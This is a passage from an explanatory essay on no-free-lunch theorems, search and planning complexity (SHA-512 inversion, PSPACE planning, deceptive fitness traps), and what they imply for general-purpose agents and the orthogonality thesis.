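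In larger problems, the functions with the most local optima are very irregular. Igel and Toussaint consider strings of ℓ bits, where neighbours differ in one bit. The maximum number of local optima is 2^(ℓ−1), which is more than half a million for strings of 20 bits. A function reaches this maximum if its score depends only on whether the number of 1s is even or odd, so that changing any single bit changes the score. Excluding functions like this is enough to break closure. Streeter (2003) showed in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold* that a tight enough limit on the functions' description length also breaks it.

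### Continuous candidates

Some problems have infinitely many candidates, such as every number between 0 and 1. Counting functions no longer works, so mathematicians usually treat the scoring function as random and ask whether all searches have the same probabilities of seeing any given scores. Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2015), in *No-Free-Lunch theorems in the continuum*, found two cases where they do. In one, the score at each point is random and independent of the others, so even extremely close points have unrelated scores. In the other, every point has the same score, so the choice of point makes no difference.

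The first case disappears if the random function must be measurable, a technical condition that allows the function to be averaged over an interval. Alabert and colleagues proved that only the constant case remains for measurable functions whose scores have finite variance. In *Continuous lunches are free!*, Auger and Teytaud studied infinite sets of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and found that the natural extension of the theorem fails there but a weaker form holds.

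Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009), in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, argue that these failures come from the use of probability. They restate the theorem without probabilities, as a symmetry of sets of functions, and prove a version for sets of candidates of any size. Alabert and colleagues give an example where the two approaches disagree. Suppose each point between 0 and 1 gets a score of 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip, except for one point, where the chance of a 1 is a third. Every function with scores of 0 and 1 is possible, so the set of possible functions is closed. But a search that starts at the exceptional point is less likely to see a 1 on its first trial than one that starts anywhere else.

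### Wolpert's reading of the theorems

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes the uniform average as a mathematical tool and does not recommend it as a belief about which problems occur. He puts more weight on a formula that holds for any distribution. If P(f) is the probability that f is the function to be searched, then

P(search a gets result r) = Σ P(f) × P(a gets r on f),

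where the sum runs over all scoring functions. The first factor depends only on the problems and the second only on the search. A search does well when it gets its good results on the functions that are likely to occur, and Wolpert calls this being "aligned" with the distribution.

Knowing only that the distribution is not uniform therefore does not help anyone choose a search. Suppose a designer knows that one candidate is the best with probability 0.7, as in the earlier example, but has no idea which one. Trying the candidates in the order A, B, C, D takes an average of 1.6 trials if the favoured candidate is A, 2.2 if it is B, 2.8 if it is C and 3.4 if it is D. The average of these four figures is 2.5, the same as with no favoured candidate. Wolpert proves more generally that all searches perform equally well when averaged over every possible distribution P(f).

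Wolpert's main illustration comes from a related theorem about machine learning. Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means testing each method on data withheld from its training and picking the one with the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the one with the most errors. Averaged over all the functions that could have produced the data, the two procedures predict new cases equally well. Hardly any scientist would choose anti-cross-validation, but Wolpert argues that preferring cross-validation requires an assumption about how the likely functions relate to the available methods, and that nobody has stated this assumption formally. He speculates that head-to-head differences, like the one between the orders A, B, C, D and D, A, B, C, might eventually justify this preference.

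## Whether the no-free-lunch theorems rule out general-purpose agents

An objective-agnostic search is supposed to work with any objective. Critics argue that the no-free-lunch theorems make this impossible. If a search can beat random choice on some objectives only by doing worse than random on others, an agent could lose its competence when its objective changes. AISafety.info reports that some people go further and conclude that fully general intelligence is impossible. Beren Millidge also cites the theorems in arguing against efficient switching between goals.

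For a planning agent, the candidates are plans. The theorems apply to such an agent only if all shuffled versions of a scoring function are equally likely, the agent sees its objective only as a black box, and search effort is measured by the number of plans the agent tries.

### Patternless objectives

Nearly all scoring functions are patternless. Suppose an agent has a thousand possible plans, each scoring 0 or 1. Of the 2^1000 possible scoring functions, fewer than 2^100 can be described in under 100 bits, a fraction smaller than one in 10^270. The uniform average therefore consists almost entirely of objectives that can be stated only by more or less listing the score of every plan. For the 10^20 plans in the earlier example, that list would fill about 12 million terabytes. Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis already excludes objectives this complicated.

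The theorems also give no reason to think that strange goals are especially hard to search for. The average gives every objective function the same weight, so if it counted against a general search for ways to make paperclips, it would count equally against a general search for ways to improve human welfare.

McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, argues that popular general-purpose methods already suit the problems people care about. Researchers keep the methods that work and abandon the rest, so a method can become specialised to a huge range of practical problems without anyone defining that range. The theorems do not rule out a method that beats random search in every application area, from vehicle routing to logic problems, and does worse only on functions that nobody wants to optimise. McDermott doubts that any existing method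 does this.

Wolpert and Macready hold that a designer must know a problem's structure to justify choosing a particular search. McDermott replies that a search performs equally well whether or not its user can explain why it works. Both points are sound, since a designer needs some knowledge of the problems to predict that a search will succeed, but the search can succeed even if the designer lacks that knowledge.

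### A fixed world with changing objectives

Even if every objective is equally likely, the scoring functions over plans may not be. A plan's score depends on the world as well as the objective. If w(p) is the outcome of plan p and u(o) is the score that the objective gives to outcome o, the scoring function is

f(p) = u(w(p)).

A new objective changes u but not w, so two plans that lead to the same outcome get equal scores under every objective.

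This usually means that the possible scoring functions are not closed under permutation. Suppose plans p and q lead to the same outcome, plan r leads to a different one, and the objective gives 1 to the outcome of p and q and 0 to every other outcome. Swapping the scores of q and r would leave p with 1 and q with 0. No objective could produce those scores, because p and q lead to the same outcome. The set of possible scoring functions therefore lacks this permuted version, so some searches can do better than others.

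For example, suppose plans 1 and 2 lead to outcome A, plans 3 and 4 lead to outcome B, and each outcome scores 0 or 1. Three of the four possible objectives give a 1 to at least one outcome. For these three, the table shows how many trials two search orders need to find a plan that scores 1.

| Outcomes scoring 1 | Scores of plans 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 1, 3 | Order 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
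| B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Average* | | *4/3* | *5/3* |

Trying plan 1 and then plan 3 is never slower on these objectives. It would be slower on a function where only plan 2 scored 1, but that function cannot occur in this world because plans 1 and 2 have the same outcome. A searcher that knows this can choose the better order without knowing anything about the objective.

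McDermott describes a similar case in programs that search for a formula to fit data. The formulas x × 2 and x + x are separate candidates but always fit the data equally well, so the set of such problems is not closed.

Rob the delivery robot has up to 16,384 seven-step plans, but they lead to at most 64 states. For any goal about the final state, Rob can test each state once instead of every plan, which cuts the number of trials by a factor of up to 256.

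This advantage has limits. Once the search has kept only one plan for each outcome, the theorems apply to the remaining plans, provided all objectives are equally likely. There is no advantage if every plan leads to a different outcome. This happens when the objective can score the agent's whole history of actions, because no two plans produce the same history.

A fixed penalty can help even then. McDermott cites a proof by Kimbrough and colleagues that if the objectives form a closed set, subtracting a fixed penalty from each candidate's score produces a set that is not closed, as long as the penalty is not the same for every candidate. Suppose one plan uses no fuel and another uses one unit, and the objective gives each plan 0 or 1 before the fuel is subtracted. Averaged over the possible objectives, the first plan scores 0.5 and the second scores −0.5. An agent that knows how much fuel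 each plan uses has a reason to try the first plan before the second, whatever its objective.

### Objectives the agent can read

In the four-plan example, an agent that knows the world and can read its objective needs only one trial. If the objective gives 1 to B and 0 to A, the agent starts with plan 3. The theorems do not cover this agent, because it does not have to learn about its objective from the scores of earlier trials.

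Counting only trials makes sense when trials are expensive. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, give the example of searching for the mix of chemicals that gives patients the best chance of recovery. Each trial is an experiment, so a search that needs fewer trials is valuable even if it does a lot of calculation between them. A planning agent can instead test plans on its world model, where a trial takes only computing time. If it can also read its objective, it may replace most trials with reasoning, though for a cryptographic goal that reasoning could take centuries.

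Many real agents are in between. An agent whose goal is to please a customer can read the goal but may still have to learn what the customer likes by trial and error.

### Weighting functions by simplicity

For an agent that does face a black box, the result depends on which functions are likely. Everitt and colleagues assume that some unknown computer program generates the scoring function, and give each function f the probability

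m(f) = c × 2^(−K(f)).

Here K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f, and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the function's probability, so this "universal distribution" favours simple functions without favouring any particular subject.

Everitt and colleagues prove that some searches do better than others under this distribution if there are enough candidates. They compare two functions that each give 1 to a single candidate and 0 to the rest. In the first, the 1 is at the first candidate, so a short program can describe the function however many candidates there are. In the second, the 1 is at a candidate with no short description, so the program needs at least log₂|X| − 1 bits, which is 29 bits for about a billion candidates. If the first function needed only 10 bits, it would be at least 500,000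 times as likely as the second. The two functions are shuffled versions of each other, so their unequal probabilities violate Igel and Toussaint's condition for a tie. A separate proof shows that searches also differ in how many trials they need to find the best candidate.

The improvement over random search is limited, however. For every search a that a computer can run, there is a constant c_a greater than zero such that

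expected trials to find the best candidate ≥ c_a × |X|.

As the number of candidates grows, the search can beat random choice by at most a constant factor. Everitt and colleagues prove this by constructing a bad case for each search. A program can simulate the search and work out a function on which the search finds the best candidate last. This program is only slightly longer than the search's description, so the function's probability stays above a fixed minimum however many candidates there are.

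A similar limit applies even to searches that no computer could run. Functions with a single 1 are all fairly simple, since a program needs only about log₂|X| bits to specify where the 1 is. But a black-box search gets no clue to where the 1 is until it finds it.

Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating these limits, because the constants may be tiny. For a search with a 100-bit description, c_a is around 2^−100. With 10^20 plans, the lower bound is then a ten-billionth of a trial, which is no restriction. With ten actions over sixty steps, there are 10^60 plans and the lower bound is about 10^30 trials. But this is a bound on the average, and it comes from a single function with a probability of around 2^−100. The search could still be fast almost every time, although the proof doesn't show that any practical search is.

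Simplicity helps prediction more than it helps search. Everitt and colleagues note that methods that favour simple explanations are, in a certain sense, optimal for predicting sequences. A search must also choose between trials that would reveal more about the function and trials that are likely to score well. McDermott shows how a search can still do badly on a simple function. If a search for high scores does well on one function, swapping the scores of that function's best and worst candidates gives a new function that is almost as simple, but whose best candidate is now where the search is least likely to look.

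### Chollet and Yudkowsky on general intelligence

The best-known disputes over the theorems are about whether general intelligence is possible. In 2017, François Chollet, the creator of the Keras machine-learning library, argued in an essay that AI could not improve itself in a runaway "intelligence explosion". He took the theorems to show that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and described human intelligence as specialised in "the problem of being human".

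Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who dismissed the theorem as a trivial statement about "random instances of an optimization problem". McDermott points out that even this description overstates the theorem's scope. Random instances of a real problem, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, are a tiny, highly structured subset of all possible scoring functions.

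Yudkowsky's main example is predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next flip a probability of

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

of being heads. The rule starts at 50% and gradually learns the coin's bias. Averaged over all possible sequences of flips, it does no better than always predicting 50%, but its generality costs very little. One standard penalty for a prediction is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the actual result. The table shows the total penalties over 1,000 flips.

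| Method | 500 heads | 730 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,005 | 846 |
| Always predict 73% heads | 1,171 | 841 |

Laplace's rule comes within five bits of the better specialist in both cases. Yudkowsky then describes more general predictors. A person can notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule misses. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can run, would eventually learn any pattern that a short program can generate. He also notes that people can function on the Moon, although they did not evolve for it, because the past still helps predict the future there.

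This is a good reply to the claim that generality is impossible, but it concerns prediction. So in an agent built from a world model and a search, it supports the possibility of a general world model more directly than that of a general search. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* argues more broadly that, because the human brain is a physical system, a theorem that ruled out machine intelligence in general would rule out human intelligence too.

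These replies depend on the assumption that the world is orderly. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proves that experience alone cannot justify this assumption. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, past problems carry no information about the next one. The paper illustrates this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature has a fixed, randomly chosen rule for answering questions, and a wrong answer kills it. After three days, the survivors have answered every question correctly, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance. They do better only if the original population favoured some rules over others. This is not a reason to prefer specialists, because a specialist's training is also useful only if future problems resemble past ones.

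### General or universal intelligence

The dispute resumed in December 2025, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes his explanation that people seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine problems they cannot solve. He added that there were "lots of mathematical arguments for this".

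Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are general because their architecture could in theory learn anything computable, "given enough time and memory (and data)".

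LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), arguing that people can handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are finite. Even Magnus Carlsen, probably the best human chess player ever, is poor at chess compared with a computer.

Hassabis and his critics could both be right. A system could in theory learn anything computable but take far too long in practice, as Levin search does. The critics' tiny sliver is measured against all possible functions, nearly all of which have no pattern, and a specialist handles an even smaller share. Neither argument shows how much efficiency a general system loses on objectives that people can state. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that calling a system general has no definite meaning unless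 one specifies the range of tasks, how often each occurs, and a limit on resources. People who use different standards can reach opposite conclusions about the same systems. For example, Johnson reports that four scholars at UC San Diego think current language models already qualify as artificial general intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This is a problem for a system that must prepare for every task in advance, but a search that starts after receiving its objective can use all its energy on that objective. Preparing for one task can also help with another, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, although training on several tasks sometimes makes a system worse at each of them.

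Instead of general intelligence, the paper recommends building systems that can quickly learn any useful task. Such a system would specialise only after receiving its task, so it would count as general-purpose in the sense that matters for the orthogonality thesis.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* sets the no-free-lunch theorems aside because an agent only needs to do well in most environments. It then asks whether generalising could be very hard for some other reason. Comparisons between general and specialised systems are better evidence on that question than the theorems are.

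### Protein folding and protein design

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of specialisation is AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chemical sequence. They expect that an AI built to "fold proteins and fold laundry" would be worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it had specialised parts. This exception makes their claim hard to test, because a successful general system might always contain such parts. Needing such parts also matters little for orthogonality, as long as the agent can use them for whatever objective it has.

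In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models that design new proteins using reasoning and computer code. In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 small proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their intended targets, a success rate of 10.9%. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, although the two rates come from separate experiments. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to supply the chemical sequences and choose which designs to test.

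The general models did better in some computer-based tests. In one that required designs built around a given structural feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 scored 93% at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, against 50% for the specialised program DiffDock-L. But the general models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is AlphaFold's task. Goldfeder and colleagues' example therefore still holds for structure prediction, but not for protein science as a whole.

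### Which standard of efficiency the theorems refute

If "every objective" means every possible scoring function, the theorems show that black-box search can't meet the absolute standard. When exactly one plan is best and each plan is equally likely to be it, any search must try about half the plans on average. The theorems don't rule out meeting the relative standard, because people paid to find the best plan would need just as many trials.

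Whether a general search can meet the competitive standard depends on what information it has. Suppose there are a million candidates, divided into a thousand blocks of a thousand, and exactly one candidate is best. A specialist that searches only the right block needs about 500 trials on average. A general black-box search has no information about which block is right, so it needs about 500,000 trials, averaged over all the blocks. So no black-box search can come close to the best specialist for every block.

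If an agent can read in its objective which block contains the best candidate, a single general search can match all thousand specialists. The theorems therefore show that black-box search cannot meet the competitive standard, but they don't show this for an agent that can read its objective. It remains open how much computation such an agent needs to turn the objective into a good plan.

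## Objectives that defeat every search method

For some objectives, no feasible amount of computation produces a good plan. Specialized agents do no better than general-purpose ones on these, because the objective or the world makes planning hard for any method.

### One needle among 2^256 candidates

Imagine a lock with n switches, each on or off, that opens for exactly one of the 2^n settings. Every wrong setting leaves it shut and gives no clue about which switches are wrong. Computer scientists call this a needle in a haystack. If every setting is equally likely to be the right one, any search that never repeats a setting needs

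(2^n + 1)/2

trials on average. With 10 switches, that is about 512 trials. With 256 switches, it is about 5.8 × 10^76, and a machine testing a billion billion settings per second would need around 2 × 10^51 years. Faster machines hardly help, because a thousandfold increase in speed only makes up for ten more switches.

A quantum computer would help more, but not enough. Grover's algorithm, which the computer scientist Lov Grover published in 1996, finds the setting that opens a lock with n switches in about (π/4) × √(2^n) steps. For 256 switches, this is about 2.7 × 10^38 steps, or 8.5 trillion years at the same speed. Researchers later proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better if it can only test settings. A lock designer can cancel the quantum advantage by doubling the number of switches.

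Limiting the agent to simple objectives does not exclude needle-in-a-haystack objectives because, as Everitt and colleagues noted, these are short to describe. For example, an objective whose right setting is specified by 256 bits takes little more than 256 bits to describe.

### The hash-function goal

As far as anyone knows, studying how a hash function works doesn't help a search method achieve Yudkowsky's hash-function goal. A locksmith who could see inside a lock, by contrast, might work out the right setting without any trials.

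SHA-512 is a published procedure that turns any file into a string of 512 bits, called the file's hash. Computers calculate hashes quickly, but changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, in no apparent pattern. Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is easy to compute but no feasible method, given a typical output, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it.

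An agent with Yudkowsky's goal of a zero hash for the whole universe would have to find out which states have that hash, and then put the universe, including its own memory, into one of them. The simpler goal of finding any file whose hash is 512 zeros isolates the problem of finding a state with the right hash.

An agent looking for a file with a given SHA-512 hash can read its objective in full. It could solve the equation 7X + 3 = 2X + 18 easily by undoing each operation in turn, but this doesn't work for SHA-512. The function mixes its input over 80 rounds, each of which uses a piece of data derived from the file. The agent needs that piece to undo the round, but it doesn't have the file. It could write the whole procedure as a system of equations, but cryptographers know of no way to solve them that is much faster than trying one file after another. Each file has about a 1 in 2^512 chance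 of success, so the search would take around 10^154 attempts. Grover's algorithm would reduce this to roughly 2^256 steps, which is still far out of reach.

Easier versions of the goal are achievable. Finding a hash whose first 40 bits are zero takes about a trillion attempts, and finding one whose first 80 bits are zero takes about 10^24. Bitcoin miners earn money by solving puzzles of this kind with a related function, SHA-256, so they are a real version of Yudkowsky's bribe. Despite rewards of billions of dollars a year, they still work by trial and error. Their specialised chips make many more attempts per second, but each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

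### How certain the hardness is

Nobody has proved that SHA-512, or any other function, is one-way. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle the P versus NP problem, which was still open in early December 2026. It asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, in the technical sense that the time grows no faster than a power of the input's length. Checking a proposed input to a one-way function is quick, so if P equals NP, finding one is quick too, and the function isn't one-way after all. A proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because it would show only that some cases of certain problems are hard, and a one-way function must be hard to reverse in almost every case.

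These definitions describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they may give little information about difficulty at any particular size. Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that even if P equals NP, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficient the new methods were.

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about the hardness of 3-SAT, without making any real problem easier. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, called clauses, each involving up to three variables. The hypothesis was that the time needed grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, disproved this with a method whose running time grows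 more slowly than 2^(cn) for every such c. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit.

A new attack on lattice problems, the mathematical basis of some recent encryption standards, has the same limitation. Anthropic's AI found a quantum method whose operation count grows much more slowly than experts had expected. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, estimates that using it against even the smallest versions of those standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

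Other discoveries may have more practical importance. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though they saw no immediate threat to the public. Their statement does not name the affected methods. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the US National Security Agency's warning three days earlier did not name them either.

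There is indirect evidence that SHA-512 is still secure. The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. NIST (2026), the US agency that issues those standards, remains confident in them. One of the standards, a digital signature scheme called SLH-DSA, depends on secure hash functions and has versions that use SHA-512.

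Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that confidence in a cryptographic system should come from its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny. SHA-512 has been open to public scrutiny for about 25 years, so the hash goal is probably infeasible for any agent, but this remains a conjecture. If someone found a fast way to reverse SHA-512, the simpler file goal would become tractable for every agent that knew the method, whether it wanted zeros for their own sake or was paid to find them.

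### Planning with a complete list of states

Planning problems can also be intractable, depending on how the world model represents states. If the model lists every state separately, a standard method called value iteration can handle any objective. It gives each state s a value V(s) and repeatedly updates all the values using the rule

V(s) = R(s) + γ × max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

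Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum is over all next states s′. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Once the values converge, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value in each state.

With S states and A actions, one round of updates takes about S × A × S calculations. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so if γ is 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error at least a hundredfold. For Rob the delivery robot, with 64 states and six actions, those 44 rounds take about a million calculations, or a fraction of a second.

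This bound does not depend on the reward. Rob's 64 states allow 2^64 yes-or-no goals, about 18 billion billion, and value iteration handles each of them within the same time, even though nearly all are patternless. So in a world small enough to list, a single general search meets even the absolute standard. Value iteration would also work in principle for the lock with 256 switches, but the list would need 2^256 entries.

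### Planning with compactly described states

Large problems need a more compact description than a list of states, so a planner describes states with variables, such as whether Rob has coffee. Three hundred yes-or-no variables fit on a few pages but define 2^300 states, about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Value iteration would have to update every state.

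A cleverer method might avoid examining all the states, but probably not in every case. In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when the problem is described by yes-or-no variables and by actions with preconditions and effects. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than a power of the input's length, with no limit on time. "Complete" means that planning is in PSPACE and that every other problem in PSPACE can be quickly translated into a planning problem. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore solve everything in PSPACE quickly, including every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but no one has proved it. Bylander's result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

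One reason for the difficulty is that a short description can require an extremely long plan. Suppose a machine has a row of n lights, all off, and the goal is to turn them all on. An action can turn on a light only if that light is off and every light to its right is on, and it then turns off all the lights to its right. With three lights, the states are

000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111,

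so the plan takes seven steps. With n lights it takes 2^n − 1 steps. For 60 lights, a machine performing a billion actions per second would need more than 36 years. The agent never faces a difficult choice, because only one action is possible at each step. The plan is just very long.

A program can still decide whether such a plan exists without storing it. To check whether state B can be reached from state A within 1,024 steps, it tries every possible halfway state M, checking whether M can be reached from A within 512 steps and B from M within another 512. It splits each of these checks in half the same way until it reaches single steps. The program stores only about ten halfway states at a time, but it may have to try an enormous number of combinations.

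The goals in Bylander's proof are ordinary lists of facts that must be true when the plan ends. The difficulty comes from how actions combine, so a goal that benefits people can be as hard to plan for as a pointless one.

### Worst cases and typical cases

PSPACE-completeness concerns the hardest cases. If the usual assumptions are right, every planning method is slow on some problems, but those problems may be rare in practice. With a thousand offices, Rob's world would have an enormous number of states, but finding a plan would still be easy because Rob can deliver one item at a time. Finding the shortest plan may be much harder.

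Arbital gives the example of protein folding, where finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary protein is roughly an NP-hard problem. Some proteins never reach that shape, and organisms can rely on the ones that fold consistently. Engineers can likewise choose designs they know how to analyse, or accept a good solution instead of the best one. Programmers routinely write programs that they know will stop, even though no program can determine whether any given program will stop.

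An agent can't always avoid the hard cases. One that wants a file with a particular hash has no easier version of its goal to fall back on, whereas a paperclip maker can choose among many factory designs. Cryptographers choose one-way functions because inverting them seems to be hard in typical cases. Worst-case results can't show whether a particular objective is tractable, because that depends on the structure of the problem and on how good a solution has to be.

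### More goals than any memory can hold

An agent cannot even represent most possible objectives. A yes-or-no goal accepts or rejects each of S states, so there are 2^S possible goals. A memory of m bits has 2^m possible contents, and under any fixed code each stands for at most one goal, so the agent can represent at most 2^m goals.

For Rob, S is 64, so eight bytes are enough to store any goal. A world with 50 yes-or-no variables has 2^50 states, so storing an arbitrary goal takes 2^50 bits, or about 141 terabytes. An agent with one terabyte of memory could represent fewer than one in 2^(10^15) of the possible goals. Compression doesn't change this, because a code that shortens the descriptions of some goals must leave others long.

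The goals people care about can usually be described briefly. "Sam has coffee" is true in half of all states, but it takes only a few words to write because it depends on a single variable.

An agent could store a goal indirectly, for example by wanting "whatever is written in the envelope over there", as Christiano suggests in a comment on Yudkowsky's article. The envelope would still need to hold 141 terabytes for a typical goal in the 50-variable world. Christiano also suggests that complicated goals might make an agent slightly less efficient even when they fit in its memory. If an agent devotes only a tiny fraction of its storage and internal communication to its goal, the goal can guide only its larger-scale behaviour. Guiding smaller details would require more copies of the goal or more communication, and a simple goal would need less of both.

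### Whether the tractability clause makes the thesis trivial

Needles and unrepresentable goals refute the absolute standard without any unproved assumptions. They do not refute the relative standard, because being paid to pursue such a goal would not make it easier to achieve.

But if strong orthogonality covers only tractable goals, it may seem to mean just that agents can achieve whatever is achievable. Geraschenko had earlier objected that defenders could define the range of goals so that the thesis could not fail. In a later comment, he compares the argument from the huge number of possible minds to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. A theorem rules that out, and he thinks other theorems might show that high intelligence restricts an agent's goals.

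The reply is that the thesis could be proved false, because the bribe independently tests whether a goal is tractable. A goal that an agent could pursue well for pay, but not for its own sake, would contradict the thesis.

Yudkowsky describes a possible case in which an agent can keep wanting paperclips only if some defect prevents it from noticing that they are pointless, and the same defect limits its intelligence. An agent that made paperclips for pay would not need the defect. Christiano suggests that useful learning algorithms might naturally pursue sensory signals, such as a reward, and that an agent might have to spend a constant fraction of its resources on redirecting these algorithms towards anything else. Both suggestions are speculative, but they show that the thesis could be false and so isn't trivial.

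Yudkowsky also excludes goals that specify the agent's reasons as well as the result, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. This exclusion is reasonable because such a goal directly limits how the agent can think.

The tractability clause makes the thesis less informative because it provides no way to tell which goals are tractable. Anyone who argues that a capable agent might pursue a particular goal must show separately that the goal is achievable, which is easy for a goal like making paperclips.

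The clause does not cover cases where a general search fails but a specialized search succeeds, as may happen with deceptive objectives. The specialized search's success shows that the goal is tractable, so the general search's failure counts against the cost premise.

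## Objectives whose feedback misleads the search or gives it nothing

Some objectives are easy for one search method and almost impossible for another. An objective is deceptive for a particular search if its intermediate scores lead that search away from the best outcome. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the tube, so to get free, people must first push them together, which seems like a step backwards.

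Needle-in-a-haystack objectives, such as the lock with 256 switches, instead give the search no direction. In sparse-reward tasks, the agent gets no feedback until it has completed a long sequence of correct actions, but the world may still have structure that a search can use, such as rooms that the agent can reach only through other rooms.

### A trap on ten bits

Suppose the candidates are strings of 10 bits. The string of all ones scores 10, and every other string scores 9 minus its number of ones.

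| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 8 | 7 | … | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Steepest ascent tries all ten single-bit flips, makes the one that raises the score most, and repeats until no flip helps. From any string with one to eight ones, the best flip removes a one, so the search ends at all zeros with a score of 9. It reaches the best string from only 11 of the 1,024 possible starting points, namely the best string itself and the ten strings with nine ones.

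When the climb ends, the search can also test the complement of its result (the string with every bit flipped) and keep the better of the two. The complement of all zeros is all ones, so this modified search succeeds from all 1,024 starting points. On a 100-bit version it would need about 5,100 trials, while a 100-bit needle would take about 6 × 10^29 on average. Feedback that always points the wrong way is therefore as useful as accurate feedback to a search designed to reverse it.

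The extra step works only because the slope leads directly away from the best string. If the top score moves to 1111111110, the complement of all zeros is no longer the best string, and the search succeeds from at most 20 starting points. *Revisiting Evolutionary Algorithms with On-the-Fly Population Size Adjustment* claims that no algorithm can efficiently solve a problem that is deceptive as a whole. That claim is too broad, because the complement step solves this one efficiently, but it would be correct if the best string could be anywhere and the other scores gave no information about its position.

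Deception is also manageable when it is confined to small parts of a problem. One test problem in the same paper has 80 bits, divided into 20 separate four-bit traps. If the position of each trap is given, a search can try all 16 settings of each one in turn, which takes at most 320 trials instead of 2^80. Genetic algorithms, which combine parts of high-scoring candidates, can solve such problems without being given the positions if they keep enough candidates.

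### Worse than no feedback

A simple evolutionary algorithm copies its current string of n bits, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. On the trap, it can leave the all-zeros string only by flipping every bit at once, which has a chance of 1 in n^n at each step. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) gives the algorithm's running times on the trap and on the easy objective of maximizing the number of ones. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) gives its running time on a needle.

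| Objective | Steps grow like | For 20 bits, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| As many ones as possible | n log n | 60 |
| Needle | 2^n | 1 million |
| Trap | n^n | 10^26 |

For this algorithm, misleading scores are far worse than no scores. But *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* cites a self-adjusting version that solves the trap in about 2.34^n × log n steps, which is tens of millions of steps for 20 bits.

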